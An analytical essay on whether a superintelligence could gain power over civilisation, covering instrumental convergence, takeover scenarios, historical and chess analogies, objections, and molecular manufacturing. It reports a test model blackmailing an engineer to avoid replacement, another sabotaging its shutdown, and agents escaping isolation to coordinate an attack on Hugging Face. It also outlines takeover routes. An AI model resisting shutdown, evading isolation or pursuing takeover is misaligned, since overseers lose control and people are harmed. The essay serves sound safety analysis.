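# The power of a superintelligence over a civilisation: nanotechnology, manipulation, institutional influence and what alignment must guarantee

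## What the argument claims

A superintelligence is an AI system that greatly exceeds the best humans, and human organisations, at nearly all cognitive work. No such system exists. Some writers argue that one could gain power over the whole of human civilisation by inventing physical technology that people cannot yet build, manipulating people in new ways, or reshaping their institutions and culture. They conclude that whatever makes such a system safe must still work when the system has that power, because by then nobody could step in and correct it.

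The question has some practical weight because a growing number of companies explicitly aim to build superintelligence. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) lists Meta and Alibaba among them, as well as start-ups with almost no other purpose. It also notes that some experts use the word for a system that surpasses the brightest individual minds, and others for one that surpasses humanity's combined intelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) places superintelligence far above artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans, and suggests that the gap might resemble the one between people and fieldmice. The argument needs a system near the upper end of this range, because one that outdid every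 individual scientist but no research institute would still face organisations that already control laboratories, money and police.

### How the argument developed

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a sufficiently intelligent machine could make itself more intelligent, that each improvement would make further ones possible, and that the machine would soon surpass people. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues recount this idea, which Good called the "intelligence explosion", in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. It gave a reason to expect minds far above the human level, but it did not explain how such a mind would gain power over the physical world.

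K. Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) offered one possible answer in "assemblers", tiny machines that would build objects atom by atom. Drexler wrote mainly about what people might do with them, and he also discussed what could happen if they copied themselves without control. Chemists, including the Nobel laureate Richard Smalley, disputed the science.

In a 2006 draft of "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", a chapter published in 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argued that intelligence is the source of human power (Yudkowsky, 2006). He rejected the objection that intelligence is no match for a gun, because intelligence produced guns. He also suggested that a fast enough mind might invent molecular machines for itself within a short time. As a conservative engineering assumption, he recommended that designers treat an AI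 as if it will have absolute power. On this view, a design is already wrong if the system would hurt people once it was all-powerful, however weak it may be today.

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the argument to academic philosophy and a wider public. It compared humanity's position with that of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on people than on themselves, and set out the "superpowers" that a superintelligence might have. Yudkowsky's essay "AGI Ruin" (2022) presented the bleakest version of the case. He offered molecular machinery as a lower bound on what a powerful mind could do, and attributed most of the danger to people having to get alignment right on the first attempt that mattered. He thought people would solve the problem if they had a century and unlimited retries. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, presented the case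 to general readers, and its title states its conclusion.

### Power, control and alignment

*Civilisation-scale power* is the ability to bring about outcomes that the rest of humanity, acting together, could not prevent or reverse. A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. A system that could destroy humanity and itself in the same act would have civilisation-scale power but no decisive strategic advantage, because it would dominate nobody afterwards. An entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, makes the similar point that domination may be much harder than destruction, since the holder may also have to withstand every later attack. *Decisive strategic advantage* also treats the advantage as relative to its time, because a technology that would have been enough to take over the world in the year 1000 might not be enough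 today. This matters for AI because an advanced system's rivals may include other advanced systems.

*Takeover* means an AI system's deliberate seizure of control from humanity. *Disempowerment* means humanity's lasting loss of influence over its own future, with or without a seizure. Amadori and colleagues describe one scenario in which a single system behaves cooperatively and then turns on its makers without warning. In another, people gradually hand over economic, political and social functions because machines do the work better, until humans control nothing important. Either scenario could lead to *extinction*, the death of everyone, but neither makes it certain. Writers in this field often treat permanent disempowerment as about as grave as extinction, reasoning that people could not recover from it.

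*Alignment* means making an AI system's goals and conduct what its designers, or people generally, intend. The word covers both following the user's intent, which means doing what the user meant, and having good values, which means aiming at things that are good for people at large. A system can do one without the other, as when it is perfectly loyal to a dictator, or when it is benevolent and refuses its owner's orders.

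Yudkowsky made a related distinction between technical failure, where the code does not work as its makers think it does, and philosophical failure, where they try to build the wrong thing and would help nobody even if they succeeded. *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, an essay replying to the philosopher David Chalmers, ranks alignment targets by difficulty. It argues that getting one of the first powerful systems to share all core human values is practically impossible. Two less ambitious targets are to give the system enough of the right goals to avoid catastrophe, or to have it safely carry out one large task as its operators intend. The essay predicts that even these will fail without a breakthrough.

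Making a superintelligence follow its user's intent may be the easier goal for alignment, but when the system has power over a whole civilisation, a guarantee of obedience protects people only if the user's intentions are good. Rendall and colleagues expect states and leaders to demand AI that serves their own interests. Amadori and colleagues warn of "snap coups", in which whoever controls a superintelligence overturns the political or military authority above them.

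Training does not automatically produce either kind of alignment. Developers train many systems by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a numerical reward, and the reward is only a proxy for what people want. Rendall and colleagues point out that many different goals can produce the same behaviour in training but different behaviour elsewhere. As evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward, they cite the August 2026 reports by OpenAI and the evaluation group METR on a break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

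### The five premises

With these terms the argument runs as follows.

1. Technology and influence have much unused headroom. What physics permits, and what people can be brought to believe or do, lies far beyond what anyone has yet achieved.
2. A superintelligence could exploit that headroom from the access it is likely to have, such as an internet connection, users who act on its advice, and money.
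3. One successful route is enough. The system does not need every route to work, while its opponents have to block them all.
4. A system whose goals diverge from ours would have reason to take such a route.
5. Failure could not be undone.

Therefore an alignment solution must hold even when the system has civilisation-scale power.

The first three premises concern what a superintelligence could do, which is little evidence of what it would do. Yudkowsky named the mistake of inferring action from ability the "Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake". A superintelligence could bake cheesecakes the size of cities, but it does not follow that the future will be full of them. He applied the point both to people who assume that a powerful AI would wipe out humanity and to people who assume that it would cure disease. Premise 4 therefore has to supply a motive. Premise 5 explains why engineers could not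 use their usual method of letting things fail and repairing them.

The conclusion is a requirement on designers, not a forecast. *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* also has five premises, but it reaches a much stronger conclusion, that early AGI with the mental machinery for all the hard sciences will very likely kill all humans. Two of its premises concern the great difficulty of alignment: by default, early systems will not value human survival, and systems that do not value it will want to kill everyone if they can. Two further premises are that developers will scale these systems until they can do so, and that no breakthrough in alignment or global coordination is likely to come in time. Someone could reject that prediction and still accept the requirement, just as an engineer can insist that a dam withstand a flood without expecting one this year.

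Disagreements about advanced AI often concern different premises. Amadori and colleagues sort expert opinion into three camps. The "dominance" camp holds that the first developer of superintelligence will gain overwhelming power over everyone else and will be able to keep its system under control. The "extinction" camp largely agrees about the power but expects the developers to lose control. The "replacement" camp doubts that AI will give anyone such power. It expects AI to do much of the work that people do now, with large effects on jobs and wealth, but not to produce military technology that lets one actor prevail over all others. So the first two camps can agree on premises 1 to 3 and argue about whether developers will meet the requirement in time, while the third sees little need for such a strong requirement.

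Each premise would fail for a different reason, and the evidence for each comes in a different place.

| Premise | What would count against it | Sections with the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unused headroom | Present technology and persuasion already lie close to their limits | What physics allows molecular machines to do; Manipulation of people; Control of institutions; Influence on culture |
| 2. Ordinary access is enough | Experiments, production and human resistance hold back even a very capable mind | Whether greater intelligence gives power over a civilisation; How quickly a superintelligence could build such machines; the sections on people, institutions and culture |
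| 3. One route is enough | The routes share a weak step and would fail together | Whether the argument needs any particular route |
| 4. Divergent goals give a reason | Capable systems have limited aims, or small errors in goals stay small | The discussion below; Why power makes small errors in goals dangerous |
| 5. Failure is permanent | People notice the failure while they can still correct it | When human approval stops being a reliable test |

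"What an alignment solution would have to guarantee" turns the conclusion into specific demands, and "What the argument establishes" weighs the whole.

### Why a system with other goals would seek power

Suppose that a system has some goal, such as proving theorems or cutting a firm's costs. If somebody switches it off, it can do nothing more for that goal, so continued operation is useful to it. Extra computers, money and materials are useful too, for a reason that is nearly arithmetic. Let A be the set of plans open to the system now, let A′ be the set open to it with more resources, and let U(a) measure how well plan a serves the goal. If A′ contains every plan in A, then

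max U(a) over A′ ≥ max U(a) over A,

whatever U happens to measure. A larger set of options cannot have a worse best option. Because the inequality holds for any U, the same means turn out to serve a great many different ends. *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* quotes the general claim from Bostrom's book, where it bears the name "instrumental convergence": sufficiently intelligent agents with any of a wide range of final goals will pursue similar intermediate ones. The examples are self-preservation, keeping one's present goals intact, better thinking, better technology and more resources.

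None of this requires malice or consciousness. Rendall and colleagues quote Stephen Hawking's comparison with the builder of a hydroelectric project who floods an anthill without hating ants. But the fact that resources are useful for most goals is not yet a reason to attack anyone. *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* concedes this, and says that the argument needs a stronger, "catastrophic" form of convergence, in which most goals favour killing everyone if there is an easy and reliable way to do it. Its reasons are that people use resources a system could put to other ends, and that they might build a rival system. The condition that killing everyone be easy matters because agents of similar strength have reason to compromise and trade, whereas an agent with a very large advantage can take what it wants. Premise 4 therefore depends on premises 1 to 3, since the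 same goal that makes a weak system cooperative could make an overwhelmingly strong one dangerous.

Experiments give the idea some support. Amadori and colleagues report a test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 read emails implying that a new system would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge was having an affair. The model often tried to blackmail the engineer. In another test, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a mechanism meant to shut it down. Both results show that trained systems sometimes act to stay in operation, but they are weaker evidence about why. The researchers built the situations, and a model might as easily be imitating stories in its training text as working out that shutdown would frustrate a goal.

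The main objection is that the pattern need not hold for every capable system. The inequality above leaves out the effort and risk of getting the extra resources. A system with a modest task and a near deadline might gain nothing from a second data centre, and it would run a considerable risk in trying to seize one. A system may also be very capable without pursuing long-range goals. In his talk *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2018) urged his audience to rethink how superintelligence would emerge and function, given the variety of AI systems people had already built. If advanced capability comes as a collection of separate services, each doing a bounded job, it is less obvious who or what would seek power.

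*An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* replies that a system has "goals" in the relevant sense if it steers towards outcomes at all. This steering may arise from several systems working together, even if people pass messages between them. The essay adds that new scientific work probably requires such steering, and that the least careful developers will do nothing to restrain it. The reply shows that dividing a system into services does not guarantee safety, but not that every such collection of services would seek more power. That depends largely on how far ahead the services plan and what they can gain by seeking it.

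Expert opinion is unsettled. Rendall and colleagues report that in a 2023 survey, forty per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI, superintelligent or not, by 2043. They also quote a review from the same year by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that such systems pose a large existential risk or that they pose none. Premise 4 is therefore best read as a claim about a tendency that holds for many goals and many designs. Such a tendency would not be enough to predict disaster, but it is more than enough to justify a safety requirement, because designers who cannot tell in advance whether their system has the tendency must plan for the case in which it does.

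## Whether greater intelligence gives power over a civilisation

Premise 2 requires that greater intelligence would let a system get its way against eight billion people. Even with a brilliant plan, the system would need people or machines to carry it out, and humans would initially control nearly all the weapons, factories and money. Whether an advantage in intelligence could make up for that depends on how large it is and what it consists of.

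### Four sources of advantage

One system can out-think another in at least four ways, the simplest of which is *speed*. A mind that runs a hundred times as fast as a human mind can do a year of human thinking in less than four days. Speed helps most when thinking is the slow part of the job, and least when the next step is to wait for a cell culture to grow or a shipment to arrive.

*Number* is the advantage of running many copies at once. A skilled chemist takes more than twenty years to raise and train, while a developer with a trained system and spare computers can start another copy almost immediately. *Coordination* is the ability of those copies to work towards one end. Companies and armies lose much effort to rivalry, secrecy and misunderstanding. Copies of one system might lose less because they start with the same knowledge and perhaps the same goals.

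*Quality* means having ideas that less intelligent minds would not reach no matter how long they worked. A thousand chess beginners with a week for every move would probably still lose to a master.

Speed and number are partly interchangeable, because the same computers can run a few copies fast or many slowly. The usefulness of many copies depends on how well they coordinate. Quality is the hardest of the four to measure, and the boldest claims about superintelligence rely on it most.

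### Bostrom's six superpowers

Bostrom asked what a system would have to be good at to take control. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the chapter on this question in his book, lists six abilities, which he called superpowers. The right-hand column of the table below adds what each would need from outside the system.

| Superpower | Use in gaining control | What it needs besides thought |
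|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Improving its own intelligence | Computers on which to train and test new versions |
| Strategising | Reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition | Good information about opponents |
| Social manipulation | Winning support, escaping human control | People who listen |
| Hacking | Stealing hardware, money and infrastructure | Computer systems with flaws |
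| Technology research | Creating military force, surveillance or space transport | Laboratories, materials and factories |
| Economic productivity | Earning money to spend on the takeover | Customers, and accounts that nobody freezes |

A system need not begin with all six superpowers. Bostrom suggested that a system skilled in AI research might be able to build the social skills it lacked. But he counted an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeded that of the rest of the world's civilisation combined. To qualify in hacking, a system would have to outdo all the security firms and intelligence agencies together, along with whatever AI tools they used, and not just the best human hacker.

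A system that outdid everyone else combined at these six tasks would be powerful by definition, but that is no evidence that a very intelligent system would outdo them. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) similarly include the capacity for revolutionary technological and economic advances in their definition of machine superintelligence. They say that they assume such a system in order to study what would follow.

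### How many copies could run

The number of AI systems is the only advantage that can be estimated with simple arithmetic. Holden Karnofsky estimated it in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), a post on his blog, Cold Takes. He wanted to show that the danger does not depend on superintelligence, because systems no cleverer than people could win by outnumbering them.

His starting point is that training a system costs far more computation than running it. Whoever has just trained one therefore has enough computing power to run a great many copies:

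copies that can run for a year = training compute ÷ (compute per second per copy × 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds)

Karnofsky assumed that training takes 10³⁰ operations and that running each copy of the trained model takes 10¹⁴ operations per second. One copy then uses 3.15 × 10²¹ operations in a year, so the amount of computation used for training could run about 320 million copies for a year. That is over a hundred times the personnel of the United States armed forces and about six per cent of the world's working-age population.

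Both inputs come from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimated the computing needs of human-level AI partly by comparison with the brain. Karnofsky chose values that fit human-level AI arriving early, around 2036. He assumes a tenth of the report's central estimate for the computing power needed per copy, though he notes that this is well within the margin of error. Doubling this figure would halve the result.

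| Compute per second per copy | Copies at 10³⁰ training operations | Copies at 5 × 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 3.2 billion | 1.6 million |
| 10¹⁴ | 320 million | 160,000 |
| 10¹⁵ | 32 million | 16,000 |

The right-hand column uses the largest training run for which the research group Epoch AI had published an estimate by September 2025. At Karnofsky's figure for computation per copy, that much computation would run a workforce the size of a large technology company's, which would be formidable but far smaller than humanity. The column is generous in one respect, because on his assumptions a human-level system needs 2,000 times as much training. If developers reach human level with much less computation than he supposed, the first population of copies will be smaller. Systems that reason at length before they answer also use more computation per task, so each useful worker needs more of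 it.

However, the formula could underestimate the number of copies, because it counts only the training budget. If training took three months, the same machines could do four times as much work in a full year. Karnofsky also expects the copies to earn money and rent more hardware, and to find ways of running on less of it, so hundreds of millions of copies could become billions.

What such a population could do depends on coordination, and the essay simply assumes that AI systems everywhere, including those people rely on for defence, are working together against humanity. Karnofsky argues that a balance of power between different companies' systems gives no protection if the systems side with one another. That is true, but it is a large assumption that they would, since systems with different developers and goals might have as much reason to expose one another as to conspire.

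He answers the objection that people could switch off the servers by saying that the copies would look for property nobody could easily shut down, held for them by human allies or hidden inside a company's own data centres. He compares them to a huge and growing population of skilled people on another planet, all trying to bring civilisation down over the internet. The comparison is a good answer to anyone who thinks a mind without a body is harmless, but it leaves out the copies' dependence on their enemies for electricity.

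### People and other apes

The oldest evidence that intelligence brings power is that people, rather than other apes, dominate the planet. Bostrom based his comparison with gorillas on this fact, which he attributed to people's slightly expanded set of mental abilities.

In a review quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis pointed out that the much larger growth in brains before humans appeared had brought no comparable gain in power. Bostrom had compared the gap between a superintelligence and a person to that between a person and a mouse. Davis asked whether it might be more like the gap between an elephant and a mouse, since elephants are cleverer than mice but do not dominate the world.

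A second difficulty is that individual brains may not explain the difference. A lone human in a forest is not much more powerful than a chimpanzee. Human power comes largely from culture, the tools, techniques and knowledge that each generation inherits and adds to. People 20,000 years ago had much the same brains as people today but far less power. Participants in the reading group's discussion made this point, and one asked why the real source of the advantage should not be better ways of storing and passing on knowledge. Another replied that Stone Age people, unlike chimpanzees, had already spread across the planet, so some of the difference must have come before writing and cities.

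The evidence fits a mixed account, in which a modest change in brains made culture possible and culture then produced most of the growth in human power over tens of thousands of years. This weakens the inference from one brilliant mind to rapid domination, since people gained their power slowly and by working together. The reassurance is limited, though, because an AI system trained on a large part of humanity's written record starts with much of that culture, and its copies can share what they learn far more exactly than a teacher and a class can. It would lack knowledge that nobody has written down, such as the feel for an instrument that a technician develops at the bench. The written record also would not in itself put the system ahead of people, who have access to it too.

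### Small conquering forces

Daniel Kokotajlo used a different kind of precedent in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and brought down an empire of several million people within about two years. Francisco Pizarro entered the larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers and took its emperor hostage at their first meeting. Afonso de Albuquerque, who usually commanded about a thousand Portuguese troops, had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean by 1513.

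Kokotajlo argued that Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso did not have overwhelming technology. Steel and gunpowder helped against the Aztecs and Incas, but armoured men could still be killed and powder ran short, while some of Afonso's opponents had more cannon than he did. The invaders were also experienced, and were good at finding allies, judging which promises they could break, and capturing rulers. They managed this while knowing little about the places they invaded and fighting among themselves. Cortés, for example, had to defeat a Spanish force sent to arrest him. Kokotajlo reasoned that if a lead of that size was enough for conquest, an AI system might not need godlike technology or irresistible persuasion either.

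Disease is the main rival explanation. A commenter on the essay argued that smallpox and other Old World infections were the main cause of the conquest of the Americas. In the Inca case, an epidemic killed the emperor and his successor, which set off the civil war that Pizarro found when he arrived. The commenter added that many African states had no better technology than the Aztecs, yet Europeans failed to conquer much of Africa until the late nineteenth century because Africans already had immunity to the same diseases. Kokotajlo at first conceded that his lesson might hold only "in times of chaos & disruption". He withdrew the concession after reading three long histories, and in a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said that his overall opinion had not changed. He also says that he is not a historian.

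His best reply is the Portuguese case, in which plague played no part. But Afonso's aim was narrower. He took ports and left the great land empires standing, so this case does not show that a civilisation can be conquered without an epidemic.

Cortés's local allies complicate the story further. For the final assault on the Aztec capital, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors. One could fairly describe this as a war between Mexican states in which a small foreign contingent tipped the balance. Kokotajlo accepts these numbers but argues that recruiting other people's armies is exactly how a small force wins. He suggests picturing a war between humans with AI advisers and humans without them, in which the advisers end up in charge.

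That seems right as a description of a mechanism, but three cases are weak evidence of how often it works, and lists of precedents usually contain only the successes. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay written with extensive help from AI, adds the Normans, the Manchus and the East India Company, among others, but doesn't count the small expeditions that failed. Kokotajlo anticipated the charge of cherry-picking. He says he predicted a third conqueror from the same period before he had heard of Afonso, and that the region's conquistadors did not have a long record of failures.

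The cases also involve no difference in intelligence between the two sides. They show that a lead in experience, equipment and ruthlessness can overcome divided opponents. Applying them to AI requires assuming that greater intelligence would supply the experience, which Kokotajlo suggests only as a possibility.

### Chess with missing pieces

Chess gives a cleaner test, because one can count each side's resources and repeat the experiment. If the stronger player starts without a piece, the result shows how much missing material greater skill can make up for.

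In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal tested whether extra pieces could make up for weaker play against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines. Titotal is rated roughly 1,100, compared with about 2,200 for a master and 3,549 for the engine, and would expect to win an even game less than once in a million. When Stockfish played without its queen, titotal won nine games out of ten by avoiding blunders and exchanging pieces at every opportunity. Exchanges increase the human's proportional lead. By the usual piece values, the human starts with 39 points to the engine's 30, and has 27 to 18 once the knights and bishops are gone. When Stockfish was missing only a rook, titotal lost about twenty games before getting a draw and played some thirty more before winning one. Titotal concludes that intelligence is a large advantage, but that there will always be some gap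 in resources too large for it to overcome.

Stockfish was poorly suited to playing at odds, though. Engines normally assume that the opponent will find the best reply, so when they are a queen down they evaluate the position as lost and do little to steer the opponent towards mistakes. Stronger humans could also exploit this. The *‘AI chess’ directory* on the site gwern.net lists a 2020 report of a 5–1 win by a player named Smerdon over the engine Komodo at knight odds.

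Volunteers then trained versions of the engine Leela Chess Zero to play people at a handicap. These bots avoid exchanges and keep the position complicated. *Search-contempt* (2025), a paper on their search method, reports that extra calculation helps them only up to a point. When the older bots searched more than about 800 positions per move at queen odds, they began to play like ordinary engines and did worse. The paper's new method added about 150 rating points against humans online.

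The grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who helps run the bots, reported some of their matches on a chess forum in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025) and *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators* (2025). Others appear in Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026).

| Engine plays without | Time for each player | Opponent | Human's result | Source |
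|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | 1 minute | Grandmaster Nikita Petrov | 9 wins, 12 draws, 12 losses | Kaufman |
| Queen, opponent without a knight | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | Grandmaster Jeffery Xiong | Won 20–14 | Leela Chess Zero |
| Knight | Blitz | Grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura | Lost 14–2 | Kaufman |
| Rook | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Hikaru Nakamura | Lost 9½–4½ | Kaufman |
| Rook | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 17 players rated from 1,900 to 2,463, nine of them with master titles | 5 wins, 8 draws, 18 losses | Leela Chess Zero |

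Xiong was the only player to come out ahead in the queen-for-knight challenge, in which grandmasters and international masters played more than 400 games at that time limit. So very strong players now struggle with the handicap that titotal found easy. The change came mostly from better knowledge of the mistakes people make, so an opponent that has not prepared is a poor guide to what an intelligent opponent can do.

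Thinking time matters nearly as much as material. The Leela Chess Zero project estimated that players gain about 600 rating points against its rook-odds bot when they have ninety minutes instead of three. With ninety minutes, a player rated 2,400 should score evenly against the bot at rook odds, and one rated 2,600 at knight odds. A slower contest therefore favours the weaker mind with more resources, and a civilisation that could force an AI system to act slowly and in the open would gain a similar advantage.

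The developers had also had plenty of practice, since the bots had played over a million games by December 2025 and could start again after each loss. A system planning a takeover might get only one attempt. Titotal lists features of the real world that would help the cleverer side and don't exist in chess, such as secret information, new technology and betrayal. But the system would also face the world's combined militaries and need electricity and servers. One reader replied that a clever system would not reveal itself while it was weak. If that is right, the contest begins only after the system has made up some of its initial disadvantage, which makes early detection especially valuable.

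### The objection that intelligence is not power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the usual chain of reasoning. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed the world while remaining tools. They consider the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent. They think power, the ability to change one's environment, is what matters for safety. Humans have gained enormous power over the last few thousand years through knowledge and tools, while their brains have hardly changed. An AI system's power would likewise depend on what people connect it to and allow it to do, which they can decide separately from how capable it is.

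They also doubt that AI can do much better than people at some important tasks. For example, they expect it to forecast elections little better than trained people do, because chance limits how accurate any forecast can be. They also expect adoption to be slow. In his slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan distinguishes between inventing a method, building products that use it, and the spread of those products through society. He stresses the gap between a model and a useful product.

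Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, make a compatible point while taking extreme risks seriously. They deny that more capable AI simply means greater danger. For an autonomous system to cause a catastrophe it would need freedom to act, access to the world, the ability to persist and weak safeguards around it as well as capability. They define a gap

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

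between what AI systems can do and what people and institutions can do to restrain them at time t. If capability grows faster than control, the gap widens. They add that nobody has an agreed scale for either quantity, and that a widening gap may still leave an adequate margin.

The distinction between intelligence and power is sound, and it corrects arguments that move from one to the other without justification. But it does not settle whether people will keep power from capable systems. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical essay on Narayanan and Kapoor, objects that gradual effects would not show that AI is continuous with earlier technologies. AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claim that caution keeps adoption slow. Its example is the chatbot Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler" after an untested update. Its owners took it down briefly, and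 after it returned, millions of people went on asking it factual questions. This is one case, and answering questions on a website gives a system far less power than running a power grid would. Still, a firm that gives an AI system more access than its rivals do may well earn more, so capability itself creates pressure to hand over power. A system could also gain access that nobody meant to give it. Narayanan and Kapoor's proposal would then depend on how well the restrictions hold against the capabilities they are meant to contain.

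In "Against the Singularity Hypothesis" (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad disputes an earlier step in the argument. An intelligence explosion requires each improvement to make the next one easier, but Thorstad argues that research usually gets harder, because people find the easy ideas first. In his best-known example, the computer chip industry came to need about eighteen times as many researchers to keep doubling chip density as it did in the early 1970s.

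The disagreement is about two numbers. Suppose that each doubling of a system's ability multiplies the research it can do per month by r, and multiplies the work needed for the next doubling by d. Each doubling then takes d/r times as long as the one before, so progress speeds up if r is larger than d and slows down if d is larger. Nobody has measured either number for systems near the human level. Defenders of the explosion can reply that r is large because a developer can add researchers by running more copies on more computers, but computers cost money and experiments need computing time too. Thorstad's argument is a good reason not to assume an explosion, but it doesn't show that progress stops at any particular level. Karnofsky's scenario requires only very large numbers of human-level systems, not an explosion.

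Katja Grace, the founder of AI Impacts, collected many of the remaining doubts in "Counterarguments to the Basic AI X-Risk Case" (2022). She too argued that human success came more from societies than from clever individuals. She added that AI agents should be compared with people using AI tools, who might lose little by making the decisions themselves. She also objected that the same argument would predict a takeover by corporations. A large corporation can do far more than any individual, has goals that differ from those of people at large, and would benefit from more power, yet corporations have not taken over the world.

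The comparison with corporations shows that superior ability and imperfect goals are not enough by themselves to give power over a civilisation. But AI may be harder to restrain, because a corporation consists of people who can refuse an order, leave or talk to a journalist, and it thinks no faster than they do. Copies of an AI system might have none of those checks. Grace's point about tools is harder to answer. It holds as long as the people using the tools can judge the advice they receive and act on it in time, so whether it holds will depend on how fast events move.

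### Where systems stood in late 2026

No AI system in 2026 meets Bostrom's condition. The most widely cited measure of AI progress is METR's *time horizon*, the time a skilled human needs for tasks that a system has a 50% chance of completing. It measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the system can work unaided. Most of METR's tasks involve software.

METR's "Time Horizon 1.1" (January 2026) put the horizon at about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to a fifth. By May, METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at sixteen hours or more, and warned that its tasks cannot reliably measure longer horizons. It had published no figure for OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra by early October. Estimates of the doubling time range from about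 three months to a little over four. If the horizon kept doubling every four months from sixteen hours, it would reach 128 hours, or about three working weeks, a year later. A system that succeeded half the time at such tasks would be valuable for engineering work, but a takeover is a much longer project, with opponents, and a failure partway through may lead to discovery.

The best recent evidence on coordination comes from an incident in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face. METR's report of August 2026 found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, and their main motive appeared to be learning how the test would score them.

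Karnofsky's scenario assumed that copies would coordinate. Here a large group of agents did so without instruction, across a barrier meant to keep them apart, and attacked a real company. But these agents came from one developer and were working on the same test, which makes cooperation much easier than among rival systems with different goals. Their aim was also narrow, and people regained control within days. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th, and by the 20th OpenAI had identified its own agents as the likely source and moved to contain them.

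## What physics allows molecular machines to do

No system, however capable, can build what physics forbids. Premise 1 is that present technology lies far below the limits of physics, and the example its defenders have worked out in most detail is *molecular manufacturing*, in which nanoscale machines build products by placing molecules or atoms precisely. A nanometre is a billionth of a metre, about the width of a few atoms. Nobody has built a molecular manufacturing system. This section is about whether one could work at all, and the next is about how long it might take to build.

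### Placing molecules instead of mixing them

Chemists usually make a substance by mixing ingredients, setting the temperature and pressure, and letting the molecules collide at random. The molecules' shapes and reactivity determine which of them bond, and where. In *mechanosynthesis*, a tool controls where molecules react by carrying a reactive molecule to one spot on the workpiece and pressing it there, which keeps it away from other places where it could bond.

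Drexler described a factory based on this principle in letters published in *Chemical & Engineering News* (Baum, 2003, *Nanotechnology*). Conveyors would bring molecular parts to tiny positioning devices, which would join them into larger parts for larger devices to assemble. The computer-controlled factory would fit on a desk and contain no roaming robots. It could make products big enough to hold, including more factories. Drexler expected it to be very productive because its parts would be so small. A part a million times smaller, moving at the same speed, travels a millionth as far on each stroke, so it can make a million times as many strokes per second.

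Drexler introduced the word "nanotechnology" for this idea in the mid-1980s, but people now use it for almost any work on very small structures. Makers of ordinary nanomaterials, such as carbon nanotubes, control the conditions under which particles form, not where each molecule goes. Biotechnology achieves molecular precision, but it uses the machinery of living cells, which works in water and builds mainly with about twenty kinds of amino acid. Molecular manufacturing would combine the precision of a cell with a much wider choice of materials.

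### What a lower bound can prove

Since nobody can yet build these machines, the case for them rests on *exploratory engineering*, which uses known physics to show what could be built before anyone can build it. Its usual product is a lower bound. Let P be the set of all physically possible designs, D one particular design, and f a measure of performance. If D belongs to P, then

max f over P ≥ f(D).

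The best possible machine is at least as good as any design that can be shown to work, even if nobody would choose to build that design. Drexler relied on this in *Nanosystems* (1992), his technical book on molecular machines. He analysed computers made of sliding diamond rods because their behaviour was easier to calculate than that of electronic ones, not because he thought them the best.

The weak point is the condition that D belongs to P. Anything that already exists meets this condition, but calculations can show that an unbuilt design meets it only if they cover everything that could stop the machine from working. A calculation that a gear will turn does not show that a factory full of gears can supply and repair itself. The bound also gives no information about how to build D or how long that would take.

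Richard Feynman's lecture "There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom" (1959) is the standard example of correctly predicting what physics permits. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an essay in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, recounts his calculation that all the books in the world would fit into a cube a two-hundredth of an inch wide, at 100 atoms per bit. Feynman knew this was a safe estimate because DNA uses only about fifty atoms per bit. More than sixty years later, engineers have still not reached the density he calculated. A two-terabyte memory card holds a fifty-seventh as much information in a storage element nearly five times as wide.

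### Machines that already exist

Biology provides the most secure lower bound on what molecular machines can do. Every cell contains ribosomes, molecular machines that read instructions from a strand of messenger RNA and join amino acids in the order specified. The chain then folds into a protein. Given different instructions, the same ribosome makes a different protein, so it is programmable in a fairly literal sense. Some of the proteins it makes are enzymes, which can help form materials other than protein, such as bone or wood.

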